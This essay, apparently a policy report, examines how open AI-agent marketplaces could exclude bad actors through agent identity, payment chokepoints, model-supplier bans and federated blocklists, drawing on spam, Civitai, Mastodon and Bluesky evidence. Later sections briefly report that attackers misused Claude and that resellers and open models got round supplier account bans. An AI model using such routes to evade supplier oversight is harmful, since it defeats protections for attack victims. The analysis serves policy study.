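Registries and deposits both require a way to identify participants, but "identity" can mean several things. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the person or company accountable for an agent, certified claims about the agent's properties, and an ID for one running copy of it. A record of past conduct is separate from all three.

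| Question | Possible evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the agent? | A verified person or company, linked to the agent | Whether the agent is competent or honest |
| Which software is it? | A fingerprint of the model, or a certificate from secure hardware | Who is using it, and for what |
| Which running copy is it? | A unique number for that copy | Anything not attached to the number |
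| How has it behaved? | Ratings, incident reports | Whether the reports are genuine, and what it will do next |

When an agent's owner is verified, customers know whom to sue and registry operators know whom to keep out, though the agent can still do bad work. Google's plan to verify Android developers is meant to provide the same accountability. Tomašev and colleagues, who raised the patchwork hypothesis, also want cryptographic IDs linked to legal owners.

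*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) notes that two agents from the same release share a software fingerprint because their model weights are identical. The fingerprint therefore can't distinguish an agent working for a bank from one working for a thief. ERC-8004 has the opposite problem. A developer in the *ERC-8004* thread objected that an agent's registered identity doesn't include the underlying model, so an owner could replace the model and keep the agent's name and ratings.

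Secure hardware could close that gap. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), the hardware can certify that a particular program produced a particular output from a particular input. It can also certify which website the program got its data from, but not that the data were correct, so the research service that relied on C's out-of-date record would still pass.

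*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed IDs for running copies of an AI system, because copies can behave quite differently depending on their instructions and on whether someone has hijacked them. An ID could link to past incidents and to any other copies that this one has started. The recipient must be able to check that nobody altered the ID on the way, that its stated issuer issued it, and that it belongs to the agent presenting it. Digital signatures can help, but the recipient still has to trust the issuer.

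Trust in a certifier can be misplaced. Chan and colleagues describe TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies but often made no checks. One study found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without one.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started with the easier problem of how businesses can identify and control their own agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a February draft, proposes to show how businesses can use existing login standards to link each agent to a user, limit what it may do and log its actions. This would prove that an agent has permission to act for someone, but not that it acts well. The draft excludes outside agents from untrusted sources, which make up most of an open marketplace, although later work could cover public-facing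 agents.

NIST received more than 600 formal responses and planned a demonstration project, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. It was still publishing design principles in October, when Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) appeared as the second post in a series. In PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), the intelligence official Doug Cossa is reported as saying that government agencies had no unified system for identifying agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said it was too early to tell whether agent IDs would work at scale, and the figures for ERC-8004 give no reason for more confidence.

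### Privacy and exclusion

Verified identity also harms some people. Someone who uses an agent to report an employer's crimes, or to ask about an illness, has good reason to withhold their legal name. Chan and colleagues warn in both papers that information linking agents to people can leak. In the 2024 paper, they also warn that governments could force companies to reveal who is using an agent. Even an ID without a name can reveal a great deal if sellers record it wherever the agent goes, much as advertisers use cookies to track people across the web.

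One reply is that the other party seldom needs to know a person's name. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only under set conditions, such as a court order, or could confirm only that a real person is responsible. This protects a whistleblower from an employer, but not from the intermediary or a government that controls it.

Ford and Strauss offer a better reply. They argue that accountability usually fails because online identities are disposable, not because they are anonymous. They propose giving each person one lasting pseudonym, which people would get by attending an event. Friedman and Resnick had described a way to issue such pseudonyms using cryptography. An intermediary checks who the applicant is and that she hasn't applied before, then signs a pseudonym it can't see, as if signing the outside of a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. Other people can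 verify the signature, but nobody can connect the pseudonym with the applicant if she waits a while before using it.

Limiting each person to one pseudonym would work well for reviewers, who are supposed to be separate people. It works less well for suppliers, because one person can own several companies and pay others to lend their names. It also makes punishment permanent, since a person who loses her only pseudonym through a false accusation can't start again. The quality of the judge therefore matters even more than it does for deposits.

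The other main objection is that ID requirements exclude people. Many users run agents on their own computers, with no company to issue an ID, and a service that requires one would lock them out or push them towards a large provider. Chan and colleagues suggest that services should limit how fast agents without IDs can act instead of blocking them. They also point to Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that gives websites free security certificates automatically, as a model for issuing IDs to agents.

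Slower service for unidentified agents is a sensible compromise, and a mild version of the dues that Friedman and Resnick thought necessary for newcomers. Free automatic IDs are more of a problem. Let's Encrypt checks that an applicant controls a web address, but doesn't check whether she controls others. An ID issued on the same terms would let a small developer prove that today's agent is the one that did good work last month, but a banned supplier could get a new ID just as easily.

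## Cutting off payment or the underlying model

A banned supplier can return under a new name within minutes, but it still needs a way to collect money and usually needs a larger company's model. Few companies can provide either, so payment networks and model developers are the most likely chokepoints in an open marketplace. There is much better evidence about cutting off payment than about cutting off models, and most of it comes from the long effort to stop spam.

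### How a card payment works

Suppose firm B sells a solvency report for $40 and accepts cards. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) lists at least five parties to such a sale: the customer, her bank (the issuing bank), the merchant, its bank (the acquiring bank), and a card network such as Visa or Mastercard that connects the two banks. B sends the card number and the price to its acquiring bank, which asks the issuing bank for approval through the network. The issuing bank can see the amount, the country and a code for B's line of business. If it approves, B's bank usually receives the money within about a day.

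Visa's rules bind its member banks, not the merchants. If a merchant sells something the rules forbid, Visa can fine the merchant's bank, raise the fine for repeat violations, and finally stop the bank from opening merchant accounts. The bank also has to cover disputed charges when a merchant disappears, and customers can dispute a charge many months after the sale. Because a bank risks its own money when it takes on a dishonest merchant, it has a reason to police merchants that Visa could never check one by one.

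Many banks refuse whole lines of business, such as pornography and online pharmacies. Banks that accept them might charge 10% or more of each sale, while a low-risk shop might pay under 2%. Banks also commonly hold back 10% of a high-risk merchant's revenue for 90 to 180 days as a kind of deposit. If a merchant had sales of $1 million a month, the bank would be holding $300,000 to $600,000, and the merchant could lose all of it after a complaint of criminal activity.

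Most small AI services will sign up with a payment processor such as Stripe rather than negotiate with a bank. The processor handles cards for many merchants under an agreement with a bank and adds its own rules.

### Why banks were the weak point for spammers

In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the step in the spam business that would be hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010, and grouped the websites by the business behind them. Then they bought drugs, fake watches and pirated software from these businesses and identified the merchant's bank for 76 of the purchases. There were only 13 banks, and three of them handled the payments for more than 95% of the goods, weighted by the amount of spam.

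| What a spam seller needs | Share of the largest provider | Cost of replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| A domain name | Almost 40% | Often under $1 |
| A web server | Just over 10% | Low, with thousands of providers |
| A bank that accepts card payments | Over 60% | Setup fees, and days or weeks of checks |

How hard a supplier is to replace matters as much as how concentrated the suppliers are. One Russian company had registered almost 40% of the domains, but a seller who lost a domain could buy another the same day. Banks were harder to replace, because few knowingly accepted high-risk merchants and nearly all Western customers used Visa or Mastercard.

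This study described the trade at one point in time and predicted what would happen if somebody put pressure on the banks. The networks' rules were evidently not stopping it then. Levchenko and colleagues knew of little public evidence on how often the networks used their power to fine banks.

### What happened when someone cut off payment

In 2011 Visa classified online pharmacies as high risk, raised its fines, and required banks that signed up new high-risk merchants to have at least $100 million in capital. Brand owners began to complain about individual sellers. An investigator would buy a counterfeit product for a few tens of dollars, the card network would trace the seller's bank, and the bank had to act or face a fine.

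McCoy and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier study, followed 25 pharmacy businesses and 15 sellers of counterfeit software for about two years. They placed 429 successful orders, which went through 30 banks, and obtained records of about 170 complaints. Sellers almost always stopped using the bank account within 30 days of a complaint.

Many sellers then opened another account. The table shows what happened when the researchers next tried to buy from a seller that had stopped using an account.

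| Next purchase | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint about a pharmacy (32) | Complaint about a software seller (16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 9% | 13% |
| Went through another bank | 45% | 78% | 50% |
| Never succeeded | 18% | 13% | 38% |

Complaints clearly drove sellers away from their banks. In this small sample, complaints did not put more pharmacies out of business, because most found another bank. But finding one could take weeks, and many sellers probably forfeited holdbacks, which could exceed $1 million.

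Software sellers did worse than pharmacies, probably because one large manufacturer complained about all of them and about each new account. A bank had little reason to accept a client who would draw a complaint within weeks. Many more of the researchers' own orders failed. One participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that the sun was setting on the trade, and a week later that every programme had closed, though a few sellers survived. Complaints about pharmacies were less comprehensive, and the pharmacies were larger and more profitable.

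Some of the surviving pharmacies disguised their transactions with the wrong code for their line of business. About a tenth of pharmacy transactions were miscoded in 2010, almost half in the last eight months of the study, and close to 70% in the last two months. The crackdown therefore made the networks' records less reliable. It also pushed sellers into arrangements that banks close as soon as they discover them, without waiting for a complaint. Other pharmacies tried to screen out investigators by demanding identity documents, and lost real customers. One advertiser reported that only about 10% of his orders still went through.

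Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, found that pressure on payments could also limit paid services that knock websites offline. So the method has worked in more than one criminal trade when someone kept up the pressure.

Cutting off payment depends on someone making test purchases and complaining, and there is often no such person. Only a brand's owner could complain about counterfeits, and two software sellers kept their accounts after they stopped selling the complaining company's products, because no other company had complained. A woman whose photograph is put through a nudify app has no investigators to buy from every such service each month.

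### Pornhub, Civitai and the game stores

Selling counterfeit goods breaks a minimum rule. More recently, payment companies have acted against both illegal material and lawful material that some people find offensive.

| Case | Material in dispute | What payment companies did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pornhub, December 2020 | Videos of children and of people who had not consented | Visa and Mastercard stopped serving the site | It deleted most of its videos and kept going on advertising |
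| Civitai, May 2025 | All sexual content, on a site that also hosted deepfakes | Its card processor left | It banned models of real people, kept adult content and lost half its paying users |
| Steam, July 2025 | Certain adult games, many about incest | Processors passed on objections | Valve, its owner, removed games and kept card payments |
| itch.io, July 2025 | Sexual games and books | Processors reviewed the site after a campaign | It hid all adult work from search, then restored free titles |

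Pornhub is the most dramatic of these cases. On 4 December 2020, a *New York Times* column described videos of child abuse on the site. Visa and Mastercard cut the site off on 10 December, ending all payment processing according to the technology news site 404 Media. Four days later, Pornhub deleted every video from unverified uploaders. Campaigners had asked for something like this for years. The column and the threat of new laws also put pressure on the company, so the card networks were not the only cause. Pornhub could survive without card payments because most viewers paid nothing. Performers who sold videos there lost income, although they had done nothing wrong.

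In 2021 Mastercard began requiring banks to make sure that adult sites verify the age and identity of the people shown, keep records of their consent and review material before publication. This rule is better targeted than cutting off payments, because an honest site can comply and keep accepting cards.

Civitai shows more clearly what gets past the rules. People use the site to share AI image models and to pay others to make models or pictures. Its rules already banned explicit images of real people, but *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) found 323 requests for deepfakes of real people among 4,847 paid requests posted up to January 2025. At least 24 of the 323 came with example images rated R or higher.

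According to Civitai (2025), payment processors told the company that same month to remove all sexual content or lose card payments. Civitai looked for a compromise and banned several themes in fictional images, including hypnosis and firearms pointed at people, 404 Media reported. In May it removed every model and image of a real person, however innocent, which *Policy Update* (2025) calls a requirement for further talks with specialist payment companies. The processor still left, a day earlier than it had promised. Civitai said it would keep the new rules because other processors wouldn't talk to it without them (*Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025*, 2025).

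The number of people buying Civitai's internal currency fell 53%, from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. Some buyers may have left because of the content rules rather than the loss of card payments. In October the company opened a separate site that has no sexual content and takes cards through Stripe. According to *Civitai alternative*, a page by its competitor Sogni, the adult side moved to its own address in April 2026 and takes only cryptocurrency.

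The payment processors failed to get rid of the adult content they had objected to, but they did bring about something most people would support, a ban on deepfake models. Some of those models then reappeared elsewhere. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) counted 33,804 add-on models on Civitai that copied real people, and cites a report that about 5,000 deepfake models moved to Hugging Face, a larger host, after the ban. If both figures are right, roughly 15% reappeared on that one site. Nobody knows how many people had already downloaded copies. The data from Ghosh and colleagues end before the ban, so they can't show whether requests for deepfakes fell.

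### How lawful content disappears

After Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, urged payment companies to act against games that depict rape and incest, the game stores removed content. Valve added a rule against games that might violate the standards of its payment processors, card networks or banks. Mastercard then denied that it had evaluated any game or required any restriction, and said its network allowed all lawful purchases. Valve replied that Mastercard had spoken to processors and their banks, and that the processors had cited a Mastercard rule on transactions that could damage its brand.

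Both accounts can be true. A bank risks a fine for handling a forbidden sale but not for refusing a lawful one. The bank puts the processor in the same position, and the processor does the same to the store. Each company therefore refuses somewhat more than it has to, and a vague rule about brand damage at the top of the chain can become a store's ban on a whole genre. The affected artist or developer often can't find out who made the decision.

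The same thing has happened to other sites. Stripe stopped serving WishTender, which runs wish lists for adult performers, after adding "fetish services" to its list of banned businesses, according to 404 Media. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that Tensor.Art, a competitor of Civitai, restricted pornographic models and models of celebrities. Amber V's *Japanese artists on pixivFANBOX face suspensions of sexual and violent fiction* (2026) reports that a Japanese site for supporting artists suspended even years-old posts in September 2026 and openly named payment processors as the cause.

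Performers can usually find another processor, but the new one takes a larger share of their income. One advocate told 404 Media that Stripe was "essentially exiling them to a financial red light district". Although their work is legal, performers pay the same high-risk rates that banks ordinarily apply to pharmacies.

Americans across party lines resent such decisions. The American Civil Liberties Union asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Mastercard's treatment of sex workers. Gun sellers, cryptocurrency firms and conservative groups have complained for years that banks close their accounts for political or reputational reasons, a practice known as "debanking". In August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told bank regulators to stop using reputational risk in ways that could encourage this. The order doesn't change the card networks' private contracts, but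 the Fair Access to Banking Act, a bill in Congress, would also stop the networks from refusing lawful businesses on such grounds.

Changes of this kind would still let payment companies cut off malware and counterfeits, but would make them less able to enforce contested values. Someone who wants to hold AI services to a stricter standard than the law would then have to enforce it somewhere other than payments.

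### When an agent pays

Cutting off card payments hurt the spam sellers partly because their customers didn't want to pay any other way. Some sellers turned to PayPal and Bitcoin, but McCoy and colleagues concluded that by all accounts this had failed. In the same period, though, Silk Road, an anonymous market that used Bitcoin, was doing well. In *Traveling the Silk Road*, Christin (2012) examined more than 24,400 items on sale there. Customers put up with the inconvenience of Bitcoin when they couldn't easily get the goods elsewhere.

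Agents could remove the inconvenience of paying in cryptocurrency. Once a user has given her agent a funded wallet, it can pay in cryptocurrency as easily as by card, and she may not know or care which it used. A supplier that loses its card processor would then lose fewer customers than Civitai did. How long card processors remain a chokepoint therefore depends partly on how agent payments are designed.

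In April 2025, Visa and Mastercard each announced a scheme for payments by AI agents. Both schemes replace the card number with a token that works only for a particular agent and within limits the cardholder sets. The issuing bank can cancel the token without cancelling the card, and the merchant can check that a request comes from an agent the network recognises.

In the version of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) that Google published in September 2025, the user signs a mandate, a digital record that nobody can alter without detection. If she is present, she signs the exact basket and price. If she isn't, she signs instructions in advance, such as "a solvency report on this supplier, up to $50", and the agent shops within them. The payment can then be made by card, bank transfer or stablecoin.

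| Method | Who can refuse the payment | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Card, including the networks' agent schemes | The two banks, the network and the processor | The issuing bank, after a dispute |
| AP2 | Whoever runs the payment method underneath | The same party, with the mandate as evidence |
| x402 with a card | As for cards | As for cards |
| x402 with a stablecoin | A company that relays the payment, if the seller uses one, and often the issuer of the stablecoin | Normally nobody, though the seller can send a refund |

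Companies have some control over stablecoin payments. Circle, for instance, can freeze the USDC held at a particular address, and a relay company can check addresses against sanctions lists. But a seller can use a different relay or none at all, and the issuer usually acts against sanctioned or criminal addresses, not against a research service that does poor work.

Even a reversible payment may not be worth reversing. The shop owner might dispute $40 for a bad report, but B won't dispute the few cents it paid C for a query, because handling a dispute costs many times that amount. Refunds therefore do little to deter a supplier that cheats on very small sales, however many it makes, unless somebody adds up the complaints.

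None of these methods records how a supplier did the work, so the shop owner's bank can't tell whether B read the company's filings, invented the figures or used stolen data. The brand owners' investigators could buy a fake watch and inspect it, and an investigator could similarly test a nudify service by buying a picture. But buying a solvency report wouldn't show where its data came from.

### What the model supplier can see

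The company that supplies B's model is better placed to judge the work. If B uses an Anthropic or OpenAI model through that company's own service, every request, including the text of the task, passes through the supplier's computers. Both companies publish usage policies that forbid fraud, malware and the sexual abuse of children, among other things. They use automated systems to scan for violations, and they investigate and close suspicious accounts.

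Both also publish reports on what they find. In November 2025 Anthropic described a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic investigated for ten days, closed accounts as it identified them and warned the victims. A month earlier, OpenAI had reported disrupting more than 40 networks of policy violators since February 2024. Like the app stores' figures, these counts don't measure how much misuse got through. At least some did, because the attackers in Anthropic's case reached their targets before their accounts were closed.

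A supplier can also change its model's behaviour for every customer at once. xAI, for instance, could have blocked topless pictures in every chatbot that used Grok to generate images, which no app store or card network could do.

But a model supplier can miss misuse, especially when an agent splits a job among services that run on different models. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm that reviewed Anthropic's first year of threat reports, points out that Anthropic sees only misuse of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may deliberately choose others. The reports therefore probably understate what the most capable attackers do.

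Companies that host other people's models or run them for customers can also enforce rules. OctoML used to run image generation for Civitai. After a 404 Media investigation found evidence of abuse, including images that internal material described as possible child pornography, OctoML blocked sexually explicit images and then ended the relationship. Civitai introduced stronger filters in the same few days. A supplier's threat to leave can produce better rules quickly, as Apple's did with Grok. But OctoML's departure did not end demand for adult content. Civitai stayed in business, and adult requests made up a growing share of the site's paid requests through January 2025.

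### Open weights and resold access

Refusing to supply a customer works only if the customer needs the supplier. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and its developer can't withdraw the copies. A host can delete its own copy, as Civitai did with its models of real people, but people who already have the files can keep using them or upload them elsewhere. They can also make new models, and *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) concludes that creating a deepfake model now takes little time, computing power or expertise.

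How easily someone can be cut off from a model depends partly on its size. Anyone who has the files for an image model can run it on a good home computer without permission. The largest language models need expensive hardware, which most people rent. The rental company could refuse a customer, but it often can't see what the customer does with the hardware.

Resellers can also get past a model supplier by opening accounts and selling the use of them to people the supplier would reject. The supplier can detect and close these accounts, but, as in any market without verified identities, the resellers can open new ones. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, mainly to train their own models. By its count, the accounts averaged nearly 700 exchanges each before Anthropic stopped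 the activity.

*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on 24 November 2026, described how both routes affected cyberattacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining hacking software, originally built for testing defences, with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The software worked faster than a human attacker, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run at scale.

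This is fairly strong evidence that account bans don't keep such attackers from getting a capable model. It doesn't show that bans are useless, or how often attackers get around them, because the NCSC gave no figures for attacks that used open models, resold access or ordinary accounts. Attackers presumably buy from illegal resellers because they can't safely use their own accounts or because the reseller is cheaper. A supplier that closes a reseller's accounts interrupts access for all the reseller's customers at once.

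The NCSC had expected much of this. Its assessment of the period to 2027 judged that all but a few highly capable states would almost certainly rely on commercial and open models, and that capable open releases would probably make attack tools easier to build. MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* reports a warning from the UK's AI Security Institute that open models could soon match the hacking abilities of specialised closed ones such as Anthropic's Mythos. A supplier that restricts a dangerous ability gives defenders time only until somebody releases an open model with the same ability.

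How useful that time is depends on what defenders do with it. The attacks the NCSC described exploited no new kinds of weakness, and Martin quotes the agency's judgement that good security practice could prevent nearly all of them. Current tools are also easy to detect, though the agency warned that later ones might not be. A company that replaces a leaked password or closes a forgotten connection is protected against these attacks whether the attacker's model was open, resold or bought through a legitimate-looking account.

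## How federated platforms exclude bad servers

Mastodon is free software for running a social network much like Twitter. Anyone can install it on a server and offer accounts to other people. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Decentralized Social Media Platforms* explains that the server can then exchange posts with thousands of others through ActivityPub, an open protocol that lets each server keep its own rules and moderation. The resulting network, the fediverse, has no owner, bank or model supplier that could cut off a bad participant, so its record is some of the best evidence on what participants can enforce by refusing to deal with one another.

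### What one server can do to another

If someone on server Y sends abuse to a user of server X, X's administrator can't close the abuser's account, because only Y's administrator controls it. X's administrator can hide the account from X's users or ask Y's administrator to act. If Y's administrator does nothing, X's administrator can defederate, which means blocking all messages between the two servers. On Mastodon, this also deletes follows between the two servers' users, including those of people who did nothing wrong.

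When one Mastodon server blocks another, the block has no effect on any other server. Mastodon had about 8,700 servers in 2025, and the administrators of all of them, most of whom are volunteers, would each have to block a bad server to exclude it everywhere.

### Gab

Gab, a social network popular with the American far right, tested this system in July 2019, when it replaced its own code with Mastodon's. Its web host and PayPal had already dropped it, and Apple and Google had banned its app. In *Gab switches to Mastodon's code*, Mastodon's founder, Rochko (2019), said Gab switched to get around the app bans, because any app written for Mastodon could also open Gab. According to Vice's *The Nazi Free Alternative to Twitter*, Gab immediately became the largest user of the software, with more than twice as many accounts as the next largest, and Mastodon had no practical way to shut it down.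 The software's licence lets anyone use it if they publish their changes to the code.

Rochko's own server and many others blocked Gab. Mastodon also stopped promoting servers that wouldn't commit to opposing racism, sexism, homophobia and transphobia, and at least one popular app, Tusky, refused to open Gab accounts. That month, Techdirt's *Gab, Mastodon And The Challenges Of Content Moderation* (2019) described the federated model as "somewhat resilient so far".

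The fediverse was resilient in that most people on other servers never had to read Gab's posts. But Gab had brought its own users and needed little from those servers. It was still running in October 2021, when Mastodon's lawyers accused it of breaking the licence by failing to publish its current code. Rochko records that Gab updated the published code the same day. Gab then carried on, because the licence gave Mastodon a right to see Gab's changes to the code but no control over what Gab's users posted.

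### What defederation changes

Most blocked servers are much smaller than Gab and have more to lose. Colglazier, TeBlunthuis and Shaw (2024), in *The Effects of Group Sanctions on Participation and Toxicity*, studied 214 defederations from 2021 and 2022. They followed 258 accounts on blocked servers and 150 on blocking servers, all of which had replied to someone on the other server before the block. They matched each account with a similar one that had not experienced a block, and compared the two over the 91 days before and after. An automated classifier scored the posts for toxicity. The percentages below are calculated from the study's regression estimates.

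| | Accounts on blocked servers | Accounts on blocking servers |
|---|---|---|
| Change in weekly posts, relative to matched accounts | −21% | −8% |
| 95% interval | −31% to −11% | −22% to +7% |
| Change in average toxicity | None detected | None detected |

People on the blocked servers clearly posted less. For people on the blocking servers, the data are consistent with no change in posting but also with a fall of about a fifth, so administrators can't be sure that blocking won't reduce their own users' activity.

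Defederation didn't make users more polite, perhaps because those on a blocked server often never learn about the block or the reason for it. If these accounts posted less and were no more toxic on average, they probably produced less abuse in total, but users may have moved some of it to private messages or new accounts, which the study couldn't observe. The matched accounts are also an imperfect comparison because administrators don't choose whom to block at random.

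Blocks on individual people seem to have less effect. In *Open or Blocked Skies?*, Sokoto, Badhuf and colleagues (2026) studied the blocklists that users of the social network Bluesky make and share. A summary by Queen Mary University of London reports that this blocking affects the visibility of more than 90% of Bluesky's content. The blocked accounts carried on much as before, perhaps because they tend to be among the most active and popular and can lose many readers and still have plenty left.

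### Shared blocklists

Administrators can save work by copying one another's lists of blocked servers. *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,807 Mastodon servers with at least ten active users. Only 364 of them (20%) published such a list, and only 169 gave reasons. Of these, 70% cited spam, 50% harassment and 34% child abuse material, but 24% cited a connection to Facebook's owner, Meta, and 22% cited adult content. An administrator who copies a list to keep out spam may therefore also block servers because someone else objects to adult content or Meta.

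Some shared lists try to avoid this by requiring agreement among sources. Seirdy Tier-0, for example, includes a server only if at least 15 of 27 source lists block it. This test is weaker than it appears if some of the sources copied from others, because their decisions aren't independent. The list also keeps its sources secret, so a server that believes it was listed by mistake may not know whom to persuade. The makers of another list, CARIAD, acknowledge that it favours the perspectives of richer countries. One moderator worried about campaigns against queer users, who already lose accounts on ordinary social networks when hostile groups mass-report them.

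Large servers are also harder to punish than small ones. Two of the moderators Zhang and colleagues interviewed wanted to block big servers such as mastodon.social for poor moderation, but doing so would have cut their own users off from a huge number of people.

### Child abuse material

Fediverse servers don't reliably keep out images of child sexual abuse, even though almost everyone agrees on banning them. Thiel and DiResta (2023), in *Child Safety on Federated Social Media*, scanned about 325,000 posts from 25 prominent Mastodon servers over two days, using software that compares pictures with fingerprints of known abuse images. They found 112 matches, the first within five minutes. That is about one post in 2,900, and the method can't detect new images. Most matches came from one Japanese server, but some had spread to others. Mastodon servers normally store copies of pictures that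 arrive from elsewhere, so an administrator who has never allowed such material may end up storing it.

Federated platforms struggled with moderation more because they lacked tools and staff than because they disagreed about values. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Addressing Child Exploitation on Federated Social Media* describes a network of volunteer moderators with few technical measures or experts to help them. Tech Policy Press' *Online Safety and the Great Decentralization* found that federated platforms were also often ill-equipped to handle harassment, spam and coordinated manipulation.

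After the Stanford report, IFTAS, a nonprofit that supports moderators, began building a shared service to check images and help servers report them. The service reached the pilot stage, but IFTAS announced in early 2025 that it would close it for lack of money. Servers didn't have to pay for the shared detection, though all of them would have benefited from it.

### Who decides on Bluesky

Bluesky divides up work that a Mastodon server does by itself. Its AT Protocol uses separate programs to store, collect, label and display posts, and in principle a different organisation can run each one.

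| Job | What its operator can decide | Who does it in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Whether to keep an account's posts online | Mostly Bluesky, plus thousands of small servers |
| Relaying | Which hosts' posts to pass on to apps | Mostly Bluesky, though others can run a relay |
| Labelling | Which posts to mark as spam, threats, pornography and so on | Bluesky by default, and anyone else a user subscribes to |
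| Display | Whether to hide a labelled post, show a warning or ignore the label | Mostly Bluesky's app, within limits the user can adjust |

Someone who dislikes Bluesky's moderation can subscribe to another labeller, or move to another host without losing followers, but few people have moved. *Bluesky, decentralisation, and the distribution of power* estimated that over 99% of people used only infrastructure that Bluesky owned. The website Are We Decentralized Yet? measures concentration by adding the squares of each operator's percentage share, and classes a total above 2,500 as highly concentrated. A company with 99% of the accounts would score at least 9,801 out of a possible 10,000.

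Bluesky's own labels therefore matter most. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) audited them in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, which was possible because the company publishes every label. In a sample of 1,000 labelled posts, the researchers agreed that 84% were harmful. They also read 1,000 random posts and judged 27 harmful, of which Bluesky had labelled six (22%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 11% to 41%. All six had labels that software applies, such as those for pornography. Bluesky had labelled none of the 17 posts that called for a human decision, such as threats and insults. Not all the missed posts broke Bluesky's rules, because it permits much of what it labels. But a user who relies on the labels to avoid insults will still see many of them.

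Human review is also slow. Labels for pornography arrived a median of 5.5 seconds after the post, while removals took a median of 8.5 hours and labels for threats a median of nearly 11 days. Bluesky received 9.97 million user reports in 2025, about 27,000 a day, and says that moderators review them (Bluesky, 2026). Volunteer administrators handle far fewer reports, but usually without specialised teams or round-the-clock cover.

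Blacksky, a service that began as a feed for Black users of Bluesky, had difficulty becoming independent. By October 2025 it had its own hosting and relay. But Sheffield (2025), in *Banning controversy reveals Bluesky’s federation isn’t there yet*, found that it still relied on Bluesky's application server for speed, and therefore on Bluesky's moderation. When Bluesky banned one Blacksky user, he couldn't see his own posts on Blacksky. Rando (2026), in *Blacksky Isn't Just Another Bluesky. Here's the Difference*, reports that by August 2026 Blacksky had a separate app, its own infrastructure and its own moderation rules, some of which its members had voted on. *Aligning Profit and People* describes how posts by the journalist Sarah Kendzior stayed visible on Blacksky after Bluesky blocked her. A Bluesky ban no longer has to remove someone from the whole network, but it still removes them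 from the app that nearly everybody uses.

Bluesky's moderation also reaches accounts that it doesn't host. Rijo (2026), in *Bluesky app gains a moderation inbox that shows strikes against accounts*, reports that Bluesky couldn't email those users and only began testing in-app notices and appeals for them in November 2026. Governments can also act through Bluesky, which runs special labellers for Germany, India, Turkey, Russia and Brazil that users there can't switch off. Singh and colleagues found only 115 labels from these services, so governments have used them little so far.

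*From Conversations to Commitments* (2026) proposes using the same protocol for shared records of dealings between AI agents and businesses. It identifies the selection of accounts that a relay collects as the point of control. Any operator can change this setting on their own relay, but doing so has little effect if everyone uses a different one.

### Email blocklists

Email is a much older federation. In the 1990s, many mail servers were open relays, which forwarded messages from anyone, and spammers used them heavily. Volunteers began publishing lists of internet addresses that sent spam. A receiving server can check the sending server's address against one of these lists and refuse the message before reading it. Since many receivers used the same few lists, an administrator who left a relay open soon had users complaining that their mail bounced. Open relays became rare within several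 years.

Email blocklists changed senders' conduct in a way that defederation apparently doesn't. An honest sender needed to reach the recipients, usually learned from the rejection which list was responsible, and could close the open relay by changing a setting. Anyone could then test whether it was closed. An administrator whose server is defederated for a "toxic community" has no comparable setting to change.

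Blocking by address was harder on small senders than on large ones. A list may block a whole range of addresses, so a small firm can have its mail rejected because other customers of the same hosting company sent spam. Spammers use Gmail too, but no business can refuse all mail from Gmail without losing messages it needs. In 2022 the programmer Carlos Fenollosa gave up running his own mail server after 23 years, because large providers kept rejecting his messages or treating them as spam. Since February 2024 Google and Yahoo have required bulk senders to authenticate their mail and keep complaints low. The rules are sensible, but two companies set them, and senders comply because they need to reach those companies' users.

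Blocklists also did not shut spammers down. In November 2008, two network companies disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting firm whose computers controlled much of the world's spam. Spam fell by more than half almost overnight, even for people who used no blocklist. It returned to near its old level by the following spring, after the spammers found other hosts.

### Browsers and certificate authorities

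Web browsers come closest to excluding a bad participant everywhere. When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate from a company called a certificate authority, confirming that the site controls its web address. Each browser has a list of trusted authorities. If an authority isn't on the list, visitors to its customers' sites get a full-page warning, so its certificates are almost worthless.

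In 2017 Google's Chrome team concluded that Symantec, one of the largest certificate authorities, had failed to supervise partners that issued certificates in its name. Google said at least 30,000 certificates were affected, while Symantec said only 127 were faulty. Google and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, withdrew trust in stages until late 2018, and Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert. In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, which had repeatedly broken the industry's rules and promised to improve. Mozilla and Apple made similar decisions. Certificates Entrust had already issued kept working until they expired, and in early 2025 the company sold its public certificate business to Sectigo.

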